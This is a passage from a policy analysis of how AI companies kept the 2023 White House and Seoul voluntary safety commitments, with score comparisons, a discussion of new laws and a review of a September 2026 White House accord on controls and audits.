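| July 2023 | Six, average 74.4% | Inflection, 36.7% |
| September 2023 | None | Eight, average 44.6% |
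| July 2024 | None | Apple, 13.3% |

Only Inflection signed early without belonging to the Forum. With Apple excluded, a statistical model would estimate the effect of signing early by comparing Inflection with the September group, which gives a drop of eight points. It would estimate the effect of membership by comparing the six members with Inflection, which gives a gain of 38 points. Both estimates would depend on this one company's score, so anything unusual about Inflection would change them.

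Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories did better because their business practices already fitted the commitments more closely. That is plausible, since the July text named models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon as examples of the industry frontier. The drafters evidently had these companies in mind, and later asked Adobe and Palantir to sign much the same list. The July group also had two more months to produce evidence, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because every company had more than 15 months.

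Wealth alone doesn't explain the gap. Apple and Nvidia are among the most valuable companies in the world and scored 13% and 50%, while Anthropic, a far smaller company, scored 80%. Building general-purpose models doesn't explain it alone either, since Cohere, IBM and Nvidia all build them and averaged 49%. The members build some of the strongest models, can afford safety staff, and face more questions from reporters and governments than Cohere does. Sixteen companies are too few to separate the effects of these three factors.

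The Forum may also help. It has published technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Its four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 78%, against 67% for Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. But the founders may simply have cared more about such commitments from the start.

The gap also varies a lot from one commitment to another. These averages come from a new calculation based on the published scores.

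| Commitment | Six Forum members | Ten other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reporting of flaws | 75% | 10% |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 17% |
| Information sharing | 83% | 35% |
| Security of model weights | 44% | 10% (0% without Palantir) |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 43% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Watermarks and records of origin | 100% | 88% |

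Other companies came closest on watermarks, mainly through default points. They fell furthest behind on finding flaws and testing models. A leading developer would need to do this work anyway, while a company that builds on other people's models might leave it to its suppliers.

The same six companies also did better on the Seoul commitments. All six had a safety framework by December 2025, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. Stelling and colleagues scored their frameworks at 24% on average, and the other six at 14%. G42 is an exception because it scored 24% without being a member, but it had help from SaferAI, where the scorers worked.

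### Promises that help or hurt a company

Companies reported far more readily on their models' abilities, which helps sell the models, than on failures that could embarrass the company. Members and other companies scored similarly on the four public reporting questions about capabilities, limitations and uses, earning 92% and 83% of the points. The gap was much wider on the three questions about safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial tests, where members earned 67% and other companies 17%. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia earned all of the other companies' points on those three questions.

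Some of the remaining companies may never have run the tests, and so had less to hide than this suggests. But testing is expensive and they had promised to do it, so they too avoided a burdensome part of their commitments. Skipping the tests is a more serious failure than keeping the results private.

The financial explanation works less well for some other promises. Watermarking brings in little revenue by itself, yet companies that generate images and audio mostly kept that promise, perhaps because they had helped write the industry standard. Bug bounties scored low even though a company the size of Apple or Nvidia can easily afford the rewards. If money were what mattered, watermarking should have scored lower and bug bounties higher.

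"Cost" therefore has to include embarrassment, staff time and the trouble of dealing with whatever outsiders find. That is reasonable, but the broader the definition, the easier it is to call any neglected promise costly after the fact. A fair test would compare the scores with ratings of how costly each promise would be for each company, made by people who hadn't seen the scores.

Among the Seoul commitments, the promise to halt dangerous models is the clearest case. A developer that kept it could lose its lead, and the companies that weakened it cited competition as the reason.

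### What companies were already doing

A company can fully keep a promise without changing anything if it was already doing what it promised. OpenAI launched its bug bounty three months before the White House commitments, and three companies had safety frameworks before they signed the Seoul commitments.

The White House scores don't distinguish practices that companies already had from those they adopted after signing. Even the automated search that Wang and colleagues used covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before anyone signed, so a programme that started in February 2023 could earn a point as easily as one that started a year later.

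To find out what the promises changed, you would need to score the same companies on the same questions just before they signed and again later. You would also need to score similar companies that didn't sign, because the whole industry was changing quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that signatories rose from 35% to 53% while comparable companies rose from 25% to 38%. The signatories improved by 18 points, but the others improved by 13 without promising anything, so the promises might account for about five points.

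Few companies make a suitable comparison. Mistral and xAI never signed the White House commitments, but both signed in Seoul in May 2024 and made shorter versions of the same eight promises, so they can be cleanly compared with the White House signers only for the ten months before that. Companies that didn't sign may also have copied those that did, which would make the promises look less effective than they were.

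Someone could still attempt this with archived web pages. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers annually on 100 indicators, is a good model for the repeated measurement, but its first edition dates from 2023, so it offers little or no baseline from before the promises. Wang and colleagues also note that voluntary and mandatory AI policies are both so recent that there is little evidence on how well either works.

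The Seoul commitments provide the best before-and-after evidence. Several companies published their frameworks just before the deadline, which suggests that the promise affected at least the timing of publication. But by then the companies also had a law to prepare for.

### Promises that became law

EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day the Seoul commitments were announced. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show they comply with those duties by signing a code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

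Companies writing their frameworks in early 2025 therefore knew that Europe would soon expect something similar, so even the frameworks that met the Paris deadline are imperfect evidence of the Seoul promise's effect. However, companies promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks, so a developer might satisfy European regulators by sending them an unpublished document and still break the Seoul promise.

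California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is closer to the Seoul text. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that covers even models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law also requires a public report with each new frontier model, which makes part of the sixth White House commitment compulsory.

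Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives those rules some force, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break, such as a promise to "consider" a pause. Such a law could therefore lead to more published frameworks but make each one less specific, unless regulators also set standards for the content.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could have affected which commitments companies have kept so far only if they prepared for it early.

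Frameworks from the nine months before the Paris deadline are therefore the best evidence for judging the Seoul promise. Anything large developers have published or revised since mid-2025 may be due more to regulation than to the promise. The laws also apply mostly to companies that build the strongest models, most of which already had a framework. Some signatories that never published one may be too small to be covered by the Californian law.

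### Three recommendations for drafting

Wang and colleagues draw three lessons from the White House commitments. Future commitments should be precise, stating a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They should target particular companies or a particular role in the AI supply chain. And outsiders should be able to verify them, for example through a standard report in which each company lists what it did for each commitment.

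The scores give only modest support to the first recommendation, because the gap between specific and open-ended promises is small and depends on how you sort them. The two scorers' frequent disagreement is a better argument for precision. The researchers suggest putting details, such as how much red-teaming is enough, in an appendix to keep the main text readable. The White House could have done this with very little effort.

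There is better evidence for targeting promises to each company, or at least for the problem targeting is meant to solve. Companies got points for promises that didn't apply to them, and the ten companies outside the Forum showed almost no evidence of keeping several commitments designed with frontier developers in mind. A later set of White House commitments, on image-based sexual abuse, gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations to match their different platforms. But the scores don't include any targeted promises, so they can't show that companies keep these more often. Targeting is also risky because a company that negotiates its own list will probably ask for things it already does.

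Whether outsiders could verify a commitment is the best-supported explanation. The wide gap between promises that outsiders could check and those they couldn't may reflect missing evidence rather than broken promises, but it does show that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept a large part of their commitments. Promises the public can't check are a poor way to earn its trust, which was one of the White House's stated aims.

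### The September 2026 accord

The Trump administration had a chance to apply these lessons when it negotiated its own voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

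The companies agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording at length. The administration and the companies added dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Layer | Wording in September | Dates added in December |
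|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | "Robust internal controls" on capabilities and alignment, in training and deployment | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Ensures that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended | 31 December 2026 |
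| Board committee | An independent committee receives the reports and oversees repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is more precise than most of the 2023 commitments. Each of its four layers specifies an action, and three now have a firm date. The promise of an auditor is also much firmer than the closest Seoul commitment, in which companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. But the word "robust" is as vague as it was in 2023. The companies also promised that their models won't access technical systems "in unintended ways", and presumably each company decides what counts as unintended.

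It is still unclear how useful the audits will be. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no detailed standards for what an auditor must test and doesn't name any auditors. An auditor who checks only whether controls operate "as intended" could approve a weak system that works as designed. In December the White House described the task differently, as hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds broader, and which description the companies follow could matter a lot.

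The accord is also fairly well targeted. All six companies had already agreed to the Seoul commitments (Nvidia only in February 2025), and the text concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it avoids most of the mismatches of 2023. The obvious omissions are Amazon and Microsoft, which were both among the six highest scorers on the White House commitments.

The accord's weakest point is verification. No federal agency supervises compliance. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, due to report within 120 days, but its subject is the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The auditor and the internal team report to a committee of the company's board, and the published clauses don't promise the public a report. Outsiders may therefore learn that a company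 has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. Publishing even a short summary of each audit, with the date and the models covered, would solve most of this problem.

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord has a usable baseline. Stelling and colleagues read the twelve published frameworks and gave seven no credit for what they said about internal auditors. The frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also barely covered outside audits, while Anthropic's covered them fairly well. If the first three companies have working audits by early 2027, that will be a visible change from their earlier frameworks. A similar result at Anthropic could mean only that it carried on as before.
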